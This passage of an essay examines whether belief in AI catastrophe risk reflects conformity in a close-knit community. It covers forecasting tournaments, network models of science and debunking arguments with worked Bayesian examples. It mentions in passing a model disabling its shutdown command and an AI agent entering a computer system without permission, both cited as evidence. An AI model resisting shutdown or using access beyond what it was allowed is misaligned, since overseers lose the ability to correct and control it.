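Researchers could still learn something by asking survey respondents for two estimates, one based only on the arguments as they understand them and one that takes other people's opinions into account. They could also ask whose estimates respondents had already seen. Without such data, nobody can tell how many independent judgments went into the community's average estimate.

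### Do members hide their disagreements?

The interviews in *Big Picture AI Safety* suggest that strong conformity pressure is not shaping what people say about AI risk, at least among established researchers, whose answers varied. Seven of the 17 experts thought that the first AI system to match humans at nearly all paid mental work would resemble the language models of the time, while four expected something quite different. Seven accepted to some degree the standard story in which an AI system with the wrong goals seizes control, and two explicitly rejected it. Three opposed campaigning for a pause in AI development and one supported it. The interviewer found more opposition to the usual views than expected.

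When asked about their field's mistakes, nine of the experts thought it had relied too heavily on abstract arguments, particularly those of Yudkowsky and Bostrom. Eight called it too insular. Their complaints included that it dismissed AI ethics too quickly, had too little contact with universities, lacked interest in other disciplines, and used jargon that puts outsiders off. Holly Elmore suspected that some of the insularity was deliberate, because people wanted to work only with those who shared their views.

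These figures are minimum counts, since the conversations didn't cover every topic and others may have agreed without saying so. The interviewer also chose people partly for their diversity of opinion, which makes the field look more divided than a random sample would. Several people criticised MIRI, but nobody from MIRI was available to be interviewed. Everyone interviewed already accepted to some extent that AI could threaten humanity's existence. They disagreed about how that might happen and what to do about it, so the interviews can't show whether someone who doubted the basic claim would feel free to say so.

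The response to Garfinkel's post suggests that criticism can earn approval as well as disapproval. The post received 194 comments on the Effective Altruism Forum and a score of 291 from readers' votes, and it was tagged with a contest for criticism of the movement. A group that runs such contests and applauds an attack on its best-known thinker doesn't much resemble the doctors who use treatment A because all their colleagues do. But Garfinkel was a well-informed insider who shared many of the group's concerns. The reception of his one post is little evidence of what happens to a junior researcher who thinks the whole field is mistaken but depends on that field for their next grant.

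The best evidence of conformity would come from comparing what the same people say in public with what they say anonymously. A gap like the one in Weatherall and O'Connor's simulations would be a sign of conformity, and finding no gap would count against it.

### Two groups that talked at length

The Forecasting Research Institute has run the most direct test of whether people who disagree about AI risk change their minds when they hear the other side. In the summer of 2022, it held a tournament in which subject experts and "superforecasters", generalists with excellent records on shorter-term questions, estimated the chances of various disasters. The institute found large disagreements between the two groups about the main risks to humanity.

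Nobody will know for decades who was right about the year 2100, so the organisers looked for a substitute. They asked people to predict one another's forecasts, on the theory that doing this well requires understanding how others think. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) reports the results for the chance of extinction by 2100 from any cause:

| Group | Best fifth at predicting others | Worst fifth |
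|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.4% | 7% |
| Experts | 1.1% | 32% |

The paper takes this as a sign that people who best understood their opponents' arguments were less worried. A simpler explanation is that the measure may reward holding the common view. Suppose most people in the tournament put the risk near 1 per cent. Someone who also says 1 per cent, and assumes that others agree, will predict their answers very well without knowing any of their arguments, while someone who says 20 per cent can do as well only by understanding people who disagree with her. The forecasts also predate the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, so they are a poor guide to what the same people would say now.

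In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 who were sceptical. The worried group were all subject experts, and most of the sceptics were superforecasters. The worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 at 20 per cent, and the sceptics put it at 0.12 per cent, according to the institute's report, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. The long exchange produced little convergence, according to *Why They Disagree* (2025). Rosenberg (2025) later presented the study in the journal *Risk Analysis*, in *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*.

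If either group had never heard the other's arguments, hearing them at length should have changed its views more. The result therefore counts against the idea that these 22 people disagreed because they were in separate epistemic bubbles. It is compatible with distrust, since people can listen to arguments they have already decided not to believe. But people who trust each other can also still disagree strongly if they interpret the same evidence differently, as the two researchers did when they saw a model disable its shutdown command.

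The size of the gap also matters. For a sceptic to go from 0.12 to 20 per cent, her odds would have to rise about 200-fold. Three good independent arguments that each doubled her odds would raise her credence only to about 1 per cent, which looks like stubbornness when measured in percentage points. Three equally good arguments on the other side, each halving a worried person's odds, would lower her credence from 20 to 3 per cent. Two months of discussion might not produce enough strong new arguments to bring such groups together, even if everyone was open-minded. The organisers had also recruited people because they disagreed strongly, so most pairs of experts would probably find agreement easier.

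Some of the disagreement is about when a catastrophe might happen. The interviewer in 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) was struck that even some sceptics see a real chance of catastrophe within the next 1,000 years. 80,000 Hours is a careers organisation linked to effective altruism, so it has an interest in the answer. People who accept many of the same possibilities may seem opposed when asked only about this century. *Why They Disagree*, which compares arguments that leading figures made on a popular podcast, finds that the dispute is mostly about how AI will develop and whether people can control it, and less about moral values.

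### Has the worry spread or been confirmed?

Concern about AI risk has spread beyond a few organisations. Krueger told Transformer that until quite recently most academics saw research on AI's existential risks as "very fringe". In May 2023 many of the best-known AI scientists signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The heads of AI companies have also issued warnings. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) cites a survey by the research group AI Impacts in which roughly 40 per cent of respondents put the chance of a catastrophic outcome above 10 per cent. Applications to MATS, a programme that pairs newcomers to AI safety with experienced mentors, rose about twentyfold in three years.

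This makes it harder to dismiss the belief as the opinion of one circle of friends. How much it supports the belief depends on how people came to hold it. When a computer scientist reads Bostrom and finds him convincing, her judgment has some value because she might have found a mistake. But she adds no new evidence, and if his argument has a flaw that experts tend to miss, a thousand more readers may miss it too.

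An engineer who sees an AI agent break into a computer system it had no permission to enter has evidence that didn't come from Bostrom, Yudkowsky or a donor. By 2026, companies and outside evaluators had reported incidents that gave many people such evidence. These incidents bear on whether AI systems go beyond their instructions, which is only part of the case for expecting extinction. Several engineers at one company may also have learned of the same incident, so their warnings could rest on a single observation.

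The growth in applications to MATS is harder to interpret. The programme draws people who already take AI risk seriously, and its funding comes from a small group of donors connected to effective altruism. Applications may have grown because new evidence has persuaded more people, because the same books have reached a larger audience, or because there are now more jobs. A signature on the 2023 statement is also ambiguous, because someone who thinks extinction is unlikely could still sign it sincerely.

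A researcher could distinguish these possibilities by asking scientists when they became concerned and what changed their minds. If many cited incidents or their own experiments, and had few ties to the older community, the wider concern would be much stronger evidence of risk than if most cited the same two or three books.

### Sceptical academics and AI companies

Similar questions apply to communities of sceptics. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* reports that the AI experts least familiar with AI safety research were also the least concerned about catastrophe. Some may be sceptical because they never encountered the arguments, which would put them in an epistemic bubble. But the same pattern could arise without anyone being misled. Suppose a hundred experts hear the basic argument, thirty find it plausible and read more, and seventy find it weak and return to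 their own work. A survey would then show that the experts more familiar with safety research were more concerned, even though the reading hadn't changed anyone's mind.

Academics also had social reasons to stay away from AI safety. Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, compared their suspicion of the field to how people feel about someone recruiting for a religion. Krueger has written that some established researchers look at claims on LessWrong, a forum where many safety researchers publish, and conclude that its users are very confident but know little. A doctoral student in a department where such views were common might have kept quiet about taking the risk of human extinction from AI seriously. Nobody has measured how often this happened, or how often doubters in AI safety keep quiet.

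Each side has a reason to set the other's work aside. Roytburg and Miller write that some in AI ethics see a focus on extinction as a distraction that postpones justice for people AI is harming now. Two of the experts in *Big Picture AI Safety* said that many of their colleagues had dismissed such harms because extinction would be infinitely worse. These are mainly arguments about what deserves attention, and neither shows that the other side is wrong about the facts. But someone who accepts either argument has less reason to read the other side's papers, which may be why so few people write papers that belong to both fields.

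The AI companies don't belong clearly to either side. Concern about safety played some part in the founding of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind, and many safety researchers work at these companies. Five of the 17 experts interviewed thought it was probably bad that the companies exist, and three thought the safety community was too close to them. A researcher at such a company may have friends who fear a catastrophe and an employer who profits from building more powerful systems, so the social and financial pressures on her can conflict.

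Companies can also stop their staff from publishing, which no informal community can do. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff checked papers and blog posts for anything unflattering. Most comments from outside the research team concerned how the work would look, and people avoided projects they didn't expect to be able to publish. A former researcher there said that claims about AI's benefits faced a much lower bar than claims about its harms. If these accounts are accurate, the published results make AI look safer than the full set would. However, the evidence comes from unnamed former staff at one company, and the article gives no figures for how many papers the reviewers blocked or changed.

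Transformer also argues that company leaders use warnings of catastrophe to present themselves as the responsible people to build the technology. So a company may have a commercial reason to emphasize distant dangers and downplay problems with its current products. That makes it hard to treat its warnings or its reassurances as independent evidence.

LessWrong and the related Alignment Forum are also selective. To join the Alignment Forum, a person must win the trust of existing members, and working in the field is not enough. But anyone can read the discussions on both forums and judge the arguments. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* proposes making this kind of openness a formal duty for safety researchers, who would publish their materials and document how they tested their claims so that outsiders could challenge them. This would be harder inside companies. According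 to *Big Picture AI Safety*, contracts limit what some researchers can say about their employers, in some cases for life.

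## What a network model can show about whether a belief is true

Simulations show that close-knit groups can agree on false claims. A critic could use this to explain why some people fear an AI catastrophe, since many of them live near each other, depend on the same donors and read the same authors. This explanation may be right, but the simulations show only that it is possible. Even a correct account of how a belief spread may leave open whether the belief is true.

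### How it could have happened and how it did

The philosopher William Dray introduced the idea of a how-possibly explanation in a 1957 book about explanation in history. Suppose a thief gets into a house whose doors and windows are all locked. An open skylight would explain how he could have got in. Footprints on the roof would support a how-actually explanation, because they would be hard to account for if he had used a key.

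It is hard to show that a community came to its belief in the way a network model describes. A researcher would have to measure who talks to whom and when each link formed. She would have to estimate the model's parameters, such as how strongly people want to match their neighbours, from their behaviour. She would also need a prediction that doesn't follow from rival explanations.

Agreement doesn't show that people copied a belief from each other, because people who had all seen good evidence would agree too. But suppose a well-known researcher halves her estimate of the risk without giving a reason. If other people had copied their estimates from her, theirs should soon fall as well, starting with those who follow her most closely. Her announcement should make much less difference to people who had based their estimates on evidence they examined themselves.

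Zollman notes that a model's results for a whole group may match an experiment even if the participants don't behave as the model assumes. Researchers therefore need to test the assumptions about individuals separately.

It may also be unclear what to measure. In their 2016 draft, Rosenstock and colleagues point out that because these models are so simplified, nobody can say which real quantity each number represents. A round in the bandit model is one batch of trials, but in a debate about AI it could be a day of online discussion, a conference or the release of a new system. Each choice would change how quickly the model predicts agreement.

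Epidemiologists have come closer to a how-actually explanation. Mayo-Wilson and Zollman (2021), in *The computational philosophy*, describe how the CDC, the American disease-control agency, asked what would have happened in a 2010 polio outbreak in Tajikistan if doctors had vaccinated children across a wider range of ages. Three groups built simulations. They could choose parameters that fitted the real outbreak and then change only the vaccination. One model showed almost no benefit from vaccinating the wider range, which few people would have guessed.

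### Fitting a model to the ulcer case

Something similar is possible for scientific communities, at least in outline. In *What is the Epistemic Function of Highly Idealized Agent-Based Models of Scientific Inquiry?*, Frey and Šešelja tried to fit their revised version of Zollman's model to the history of peptic ulcers. By their chronology, research lasted at least 90 years, and for about 30 of those years scientists pursued only the acid theory. They therefore kept only simulations in which both theories had supporters at the start and the group agreed on one theory for less than a third of the run.

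| Network | Simulations with both theories present at the start | Simulations that fit the chronology | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring | 309,932 | 21,705 | 7.0% |
| Complete | 310,010 | 1,802 | 0.6% |

Histories like this were about twelve times as common in the ring. Frey and Šešelja conclude that wide sharing of results probably wasn't why doctors abandoned the bacterial theory, because a fully connected community would rarely have kept both theories going for so long. They think it more likely that scientists didn't criticise one another enough, or were too quick to treat a small difference between the theories as decisive.

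The fit depends on the accuracy of the chronology, which Frey and Šešelja considered uncontroversial. Radomski and colleagues' later search suggested that almost nobody was pursuing the bacterial theory even before Palmer's study. If so, agreement on the acid theory lasted much longer than 30 years, and Frey and Šešelja kept the wrong simulations. They call their analysis a first step because they had not matched the size of the community or the length of a round to real data.

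### What simplified models are good for

Frey and Šešelja also doubt that a how-possibly explanation is worth much by itself. They quote a joke model by Paul Pfleiderer, which leaves out liver disease, drunk driving, job loss and every other harm from alcohol, and so implies that people should drink during all their waking hours. That could be true in a world without those harms, but we learn nothing from it about ours. Frey and Šešelja think a useful model should help us work out what would have happened if some factor had been different. A model with many unrealistic assumptions may fail that test because nobody can tell which assumption produced the result.

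Other critics have focused on using such models to give advice, which usually involves predicting what will happen if people follow it. Pesonen's *Highly idealized models of scientific inquiry as conceptual systems* reviews this debate. Martini and Pinto objected that modellers had not calibrated or tested their models against data, and Thicke (2020) questioned whether the models represent science accurately.

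Pesonen, Aydinonat, Reijula and Ylikoski (2021) argue that network models of belief are closer to arguments than to experiments. Readers therefore have to judge a model together with the claim it is meant to support or challenge. Šešelja similarly argues that the models mainly serve to explore ideas but can still teach us something about scientific rationality in general.

Mayo-Wilson and Zollman defend the models by comparing them with thought experiments. Philosophers often ask readers to imagine how a whole society would behave, but people are bad at this because a society's many members keep reacting to one another. Thomas Schelling's model of segregation shows how wrong such guesses can be. Two types of people live on a grid, and each person moves if fewer than a third of her neighbours are of her own type. They end up in neighbourhoods where, on average, about three quarters of their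 neighbours are of their own type. Someone who saw only the final map might wrongly infer that everyone had wanted this much segregation.

Schelling's model can correct that inference without fitting any actual city. Similarly, science policy-makers often assume that more sharing always helps if scientists are honest. Zollman's first model gives them a reason to check for exceptions, even if the effect appears only under narrow conditions. Mayo-Wilson and Zollman add that anyone who predicts how a group will behave is already using a model, perhaps without noticing its assumptions. A person who says "they only believe it because they all talk to each other" is assuming something about what people pass on, whether they fear disagreeing, and what they do with contrary evidence. In the simulations, changing those assumptions often changed the result.

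Learning a model can also bias researchers. Pesonen argues that researchers absorb the models they use, which then shape their intuitions about new cases, not always for the better. Someone who has learned Zollman's model may start to think that every close-knit group stopped searching too early, even groups that never ran a trial.

The critics and defenders are partly discussing different uses of network models. One possible case is enough to refute the claim that honest communication never does harm. But someone who wants to discredit a particular group's belief needs to establish that communication misled that group, and a possible case is not enough for that.

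### The debunking argument

A debunking argument tries to show that a belief is unjustified because its causes have no suitable connection to its truth. Suppose you believe a room is at 20 degrees because its thermometer reads 20, and then discover that the needle has been stuck there for years. You no longer have a good reason for your belief, although the room may well be at 20 degrees.

Applied to AI risk belief, the argument is:

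1. A tightly connected network produced the belief that advanced AI has a substantial chance of causing human extinction or a comparable catastrophe.
2. That network would probably have produced the belief even if it were false.
3. The people who hold the belief have no independent support for it.

Therefore, their belief is unjustified.

Even if all three premises are true, it follows only that these people's confidence gives us no reason to think AI is dangerous, not that AI is safe.

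The first premise is a causal claim, and it doesn't follow from the fact that many believers know one another. They may have become worried separately and then sought each other out. A training programme that has to turn people away could help test the premise. Its organisers could ask applicants who only just got in and those who only just missed out for their credences before the programme and a year later. If the two groups still had similar credences, joining the community probably did little to produce the belief. If those who got in had become more worried than those who missed out, joining probably did change their minds, but perhaps by exposing them to more evidence.

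The premise also covers too many people. It may be true of someone who became worried after moving in with safety researchers, but false of a computer scientist in another country who became worried after studying how AI systems behave. A debunking argument has to address these cases separately.

### How much a tight community's agreement is worth

The second premise concerns what the network would have done if the belief were false. We can give this some numbers, which are invented. Suppose a community would come to agree on a certain claim 95 per cent of the time if the claim were true. If it were false, a loosely linked community would still agree on it 30 per cent of the time, and a tightly linked one 60 per cent of the time. An outsider starts with credence 0.10 in the claim and then learns that the community agrees on it. By Bayes' rule, if the community is loosely linked, her new credence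 is:

(0.10 × 0.95) / (0.10 × 0.95 + 0.90 × 0.30) = 0.26

If the community is tightly linked, 0.60 replaces 0.30 and her new credence is 0.15.

So if she had thought the community was loosely linked and then learned that it was tightly linked, she should lower her credence from 0.26 to 0.15. But she shouldn't lower it below the 0.10 she started with, because tight links weaken the community's testimony without turning it into evidence against the claim.

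The second premise is true in this example, because the tight community would have agreed on a false claim 60 per cent of the time. Its agreement is still some evidence for the claim, because it would have agreed on a true claim more often than that. To show that the agreement is no evidence at all, the debunker needs the stronger premise that the community would be just as likely to agree on the claim whether it was true or false.

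| Chance of agreeing if the claim is false | Credence after agreement, starting from 0.10 | Credence after agreement, starting from 0.50 |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.26 | 0.76 |
| 60% | 0.15 | 0.61 |
| 80% | 0.12 | 0.54 |
| 95% | 0.10 | 0.50 |

In the last row, the community is equally likely to agree on the claim whether it is true or false, just as Carol in the marble game would have guessed red whatever she drew. Its agreement is therefore not evidence either way. Agreement would count against the claim only if the community were more likely to agree on it when it was false. That could happen in a club that admits only people who reject well-supported views, but it doesn't follow from having many links.

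An outsider may still have another reason to lower her credence. Suppose that well-informed people outside the community have examined its arguments and remain unconvinced. She thinks the arguments would fail to persuade them 50 per cent of the time if the claim were true, and 80 per cent of the time if it were false. Their doubt then multiplies her odds by 0.5/0.8, or 0.625. The tight community's agreement had multiplied them by 0.95/0.60, or about 1.58. If the two pieces of evidence are independent, they almost cancel out, and her credence returns to about 0.10. The outsiders' doubt would be much weaker evidence if they had never looked at the arguments.

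### Where the numbers could come from

Nobody knows the real probabilities for communities that hold beliefs about AI, but simulations can suggest what affects them. Social pressure may matter more than the number of links. In Weatherall and O'Connor's simulations, groups without conformity pressure settled on the better option 24 times as often as on the worse one. An observer who knew only that such a group had settled on an option would multiply her odds that it was the better one by 24. Under strong conformity, she would multiply them by only 1.25. Starting from a credence of 0.10, she would end at 0.73 in the first case and 0.12 in the second.

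These figures describe simulated people choosing between two options that they can test, so we can't use them to estimate how often a community of researchers would come to fear a danger that didn't exist. To estimate that, we could collect cases in which close-knit communities made alarming or reassuring claims that later evidence settled, and count how often they were right. We would have to choose the cases without looking at how they turned out. Frey and Šešelja mention the worry that philosophers pick historical cases to suit their views, and someone could easily do that here by listing only cults and financial bubbles, or only small circles that were right before everyone else.

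The cases would also have to resemble the AI debate in other ways, such as how easily people could check the claims and what they gained by agreeing. A record of how often close-knit surgeons were right about operations would be little help in judging a community that argues over events that haven't happened yet. For now, debunkers and members are both guessing when they disagree about whether the AI safety community would "probably" have reached its belief anyway.

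### Evidence that an outsider can check

The third premise is that the believers have only one another to rely on. This is false of anyone who has evidence or arguments that an outsider can check. A debunking argument gives others reason to discount a person's word, but not the evidence she points to. If Robin Warren had belonged to a tiny clique that believed in stomach bacteria, other doctors would have had good reason to discount the clique's confidence, but they could still have stained their own samples with silver and looked at them through a microscope.

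Suppose the outsider with credence 0.15 learns of an experiment whose result is 80 per cent likely if the claim is true and 20 per cent likely if it is false. She repeats the experiment and gets the same result. Her result multiplies her odds by four and raises her credence to 0.41. The calculation doesn't include how many friends the original researchers have in common.

Their friendships might also matter because a close-knit group may run only the kinds of test that tend to find danger, or publish only the alarming results. The outsider can check one result by repeating the experiment, but she can't learn that way how many reassuring results the researchers left out. She would need to see the full list of tests they planned, or choose some tests herself. A company that publishes only reassuring results creates the same problem.

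Outsiders can check some arguments more fully than others. Anyone who follows a mathematical proof can accept its conclusion regardless of who wrote it. But nobody can safely test some parts of the case for expecting an AI catastrophe, so an outsider may have to rely on judgment for those parts.

A believer who has checked some of the evidence may still be too confident. Suppose her credence is 0.40 based on the evidence she has examined, and rises to 0.70 when she hears that everyone she respects is more worried than she is. If she then learns that they had mostly copied one another, she should move back towards 0.40, but she has no reason to move towards zero. A debunking argument can therefore lead someone to lower her confidence only partway, whereas the three-premise version treats the belief as either justified or not.

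### The same argument against confident sceptics

The same reasoning applies whichever side a community takes. A university department or a company's engineers may all agree that AI poses no risk of catastrophe, and may talk mostly to one another. A debunker can use the same three premises against them by replacing fear of catastrophe with confidence that there is no such risk.

The outsider's credence of 0.10 in a catastrophe means she has credence 0.90 that there will be none. If a sceptical community with the same error rates as before agrees that there will be none, its agreement raises the 0.90 to 0.97 when the community is loosely linked and to 0.93 when it is tightly linked. If she hears from one tightly linked community on each side, with equal error rates and no shared sources, the two cancel out and her credence in a catastrophe stays at 0.10.

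Some real communities may be more prone to false agreement than others, and finding that one is would be a good reason to give its views less weight. But that comparison requires evidence about both communities. A critic who studies only the community he disagrees with will find reasons to discount it, and may not notice that they apply equally to his own colleagues.

Some sceptics may reply that they don't need any support, because extinction is so unusual that the burden of proof lies with those who predict it. That may be a good argument for starting with a low credence, but it has nothing to do with networks. Many people who don't fear an AI catastrophe have never considered the question. Their lack of concern doesn't add to the evidence that there is no danger, because they would be unconcerned either way.

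Pesonen observes that the researchers who build these models have also tended to converge on a few templates, such as Zollman's. If convergence in a small field were enough to discredit its conclusions, it would also discredit the models that a debunker relies on. A reader can instead judge the models by examining their assumptions and running the code, as Rosenstock and colleagues did with Zollman's.

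### When independent support is thin

The debunker's strongest case concerns people who have examined the arguments for themselves. Much of the argument for AI catastrophe depends on judgments that are hard to check, such as whether a story about a future system is plausible, which historical comparison fits, or whether an objection is serious. A newcomer may learn how to make these judgments from the people whose conclusions she later evaluates. If she then reads an argument carefully and finds it convincing, her honest opinion provides little independent support for it, because her teachers' views shaped the standards she used. This is true even if she never felt pressure to agree.

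Suppose that before training in a community, a thoughtful person would find a certain argument convincing 90 per cent of the time if its conclusion were true and 50 per cent if it were false. After a year of that training, the figures are 98 and 90 per cent. Her approval would have multiplied an outsider's odds that the conclusion is true by 1.8 before the training, but multiplies them by only about 1.09 afterwards.

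The difference grows as more people give their opinions. If ten untrained people judged the argument independently and all found it convincing, an outsider's credence would rise from 0.10 to 0.98. If ten trained people did so, it would rise only to 0.21. It would rise even less if the trained people shared a teacher, because their mistakes would be correlated.

Learning judgment from a group is not suspicious in itself. Radiologists learn from other radiologists what a tumour looks like on a scan, and outsiders often can't follow their reasoning. But a biopsy can later show whether a radiologist was right, so a hospital can find out if its teachers have been passing on a mistake. No comparable test can show which stories about human extinction were plausible. AI researchers get feedback on narrower questions, such as what the next system will be able to do, but someone could forecast those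 well and still misjudge whether people would lose control of a much more capable system.

If so, a believer should rely less on her sense that the argument is obviously right, and less on the number of intelligent people who share that sense. Likewise, someone who learned in a sceptical department that talk of extinction is science fiction may find the same argument obviously silly, and his reaction would be equally weak evidence.

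To measure how much of an argument's appeal comes from training, researchers could write it out without the community's jargon and give it to people who have studied accidents in other fields, such as aviation or nuclear power, but have never taken part in the AI debate. If these people found each step about as plausible as members of the AI safety community did, the debunker's case would be weaker. If they found the steps much less plausible, the researchers would still have to find out whether the outsiders lacked knowledge that the members had or the members had learned to overlook a flaw.
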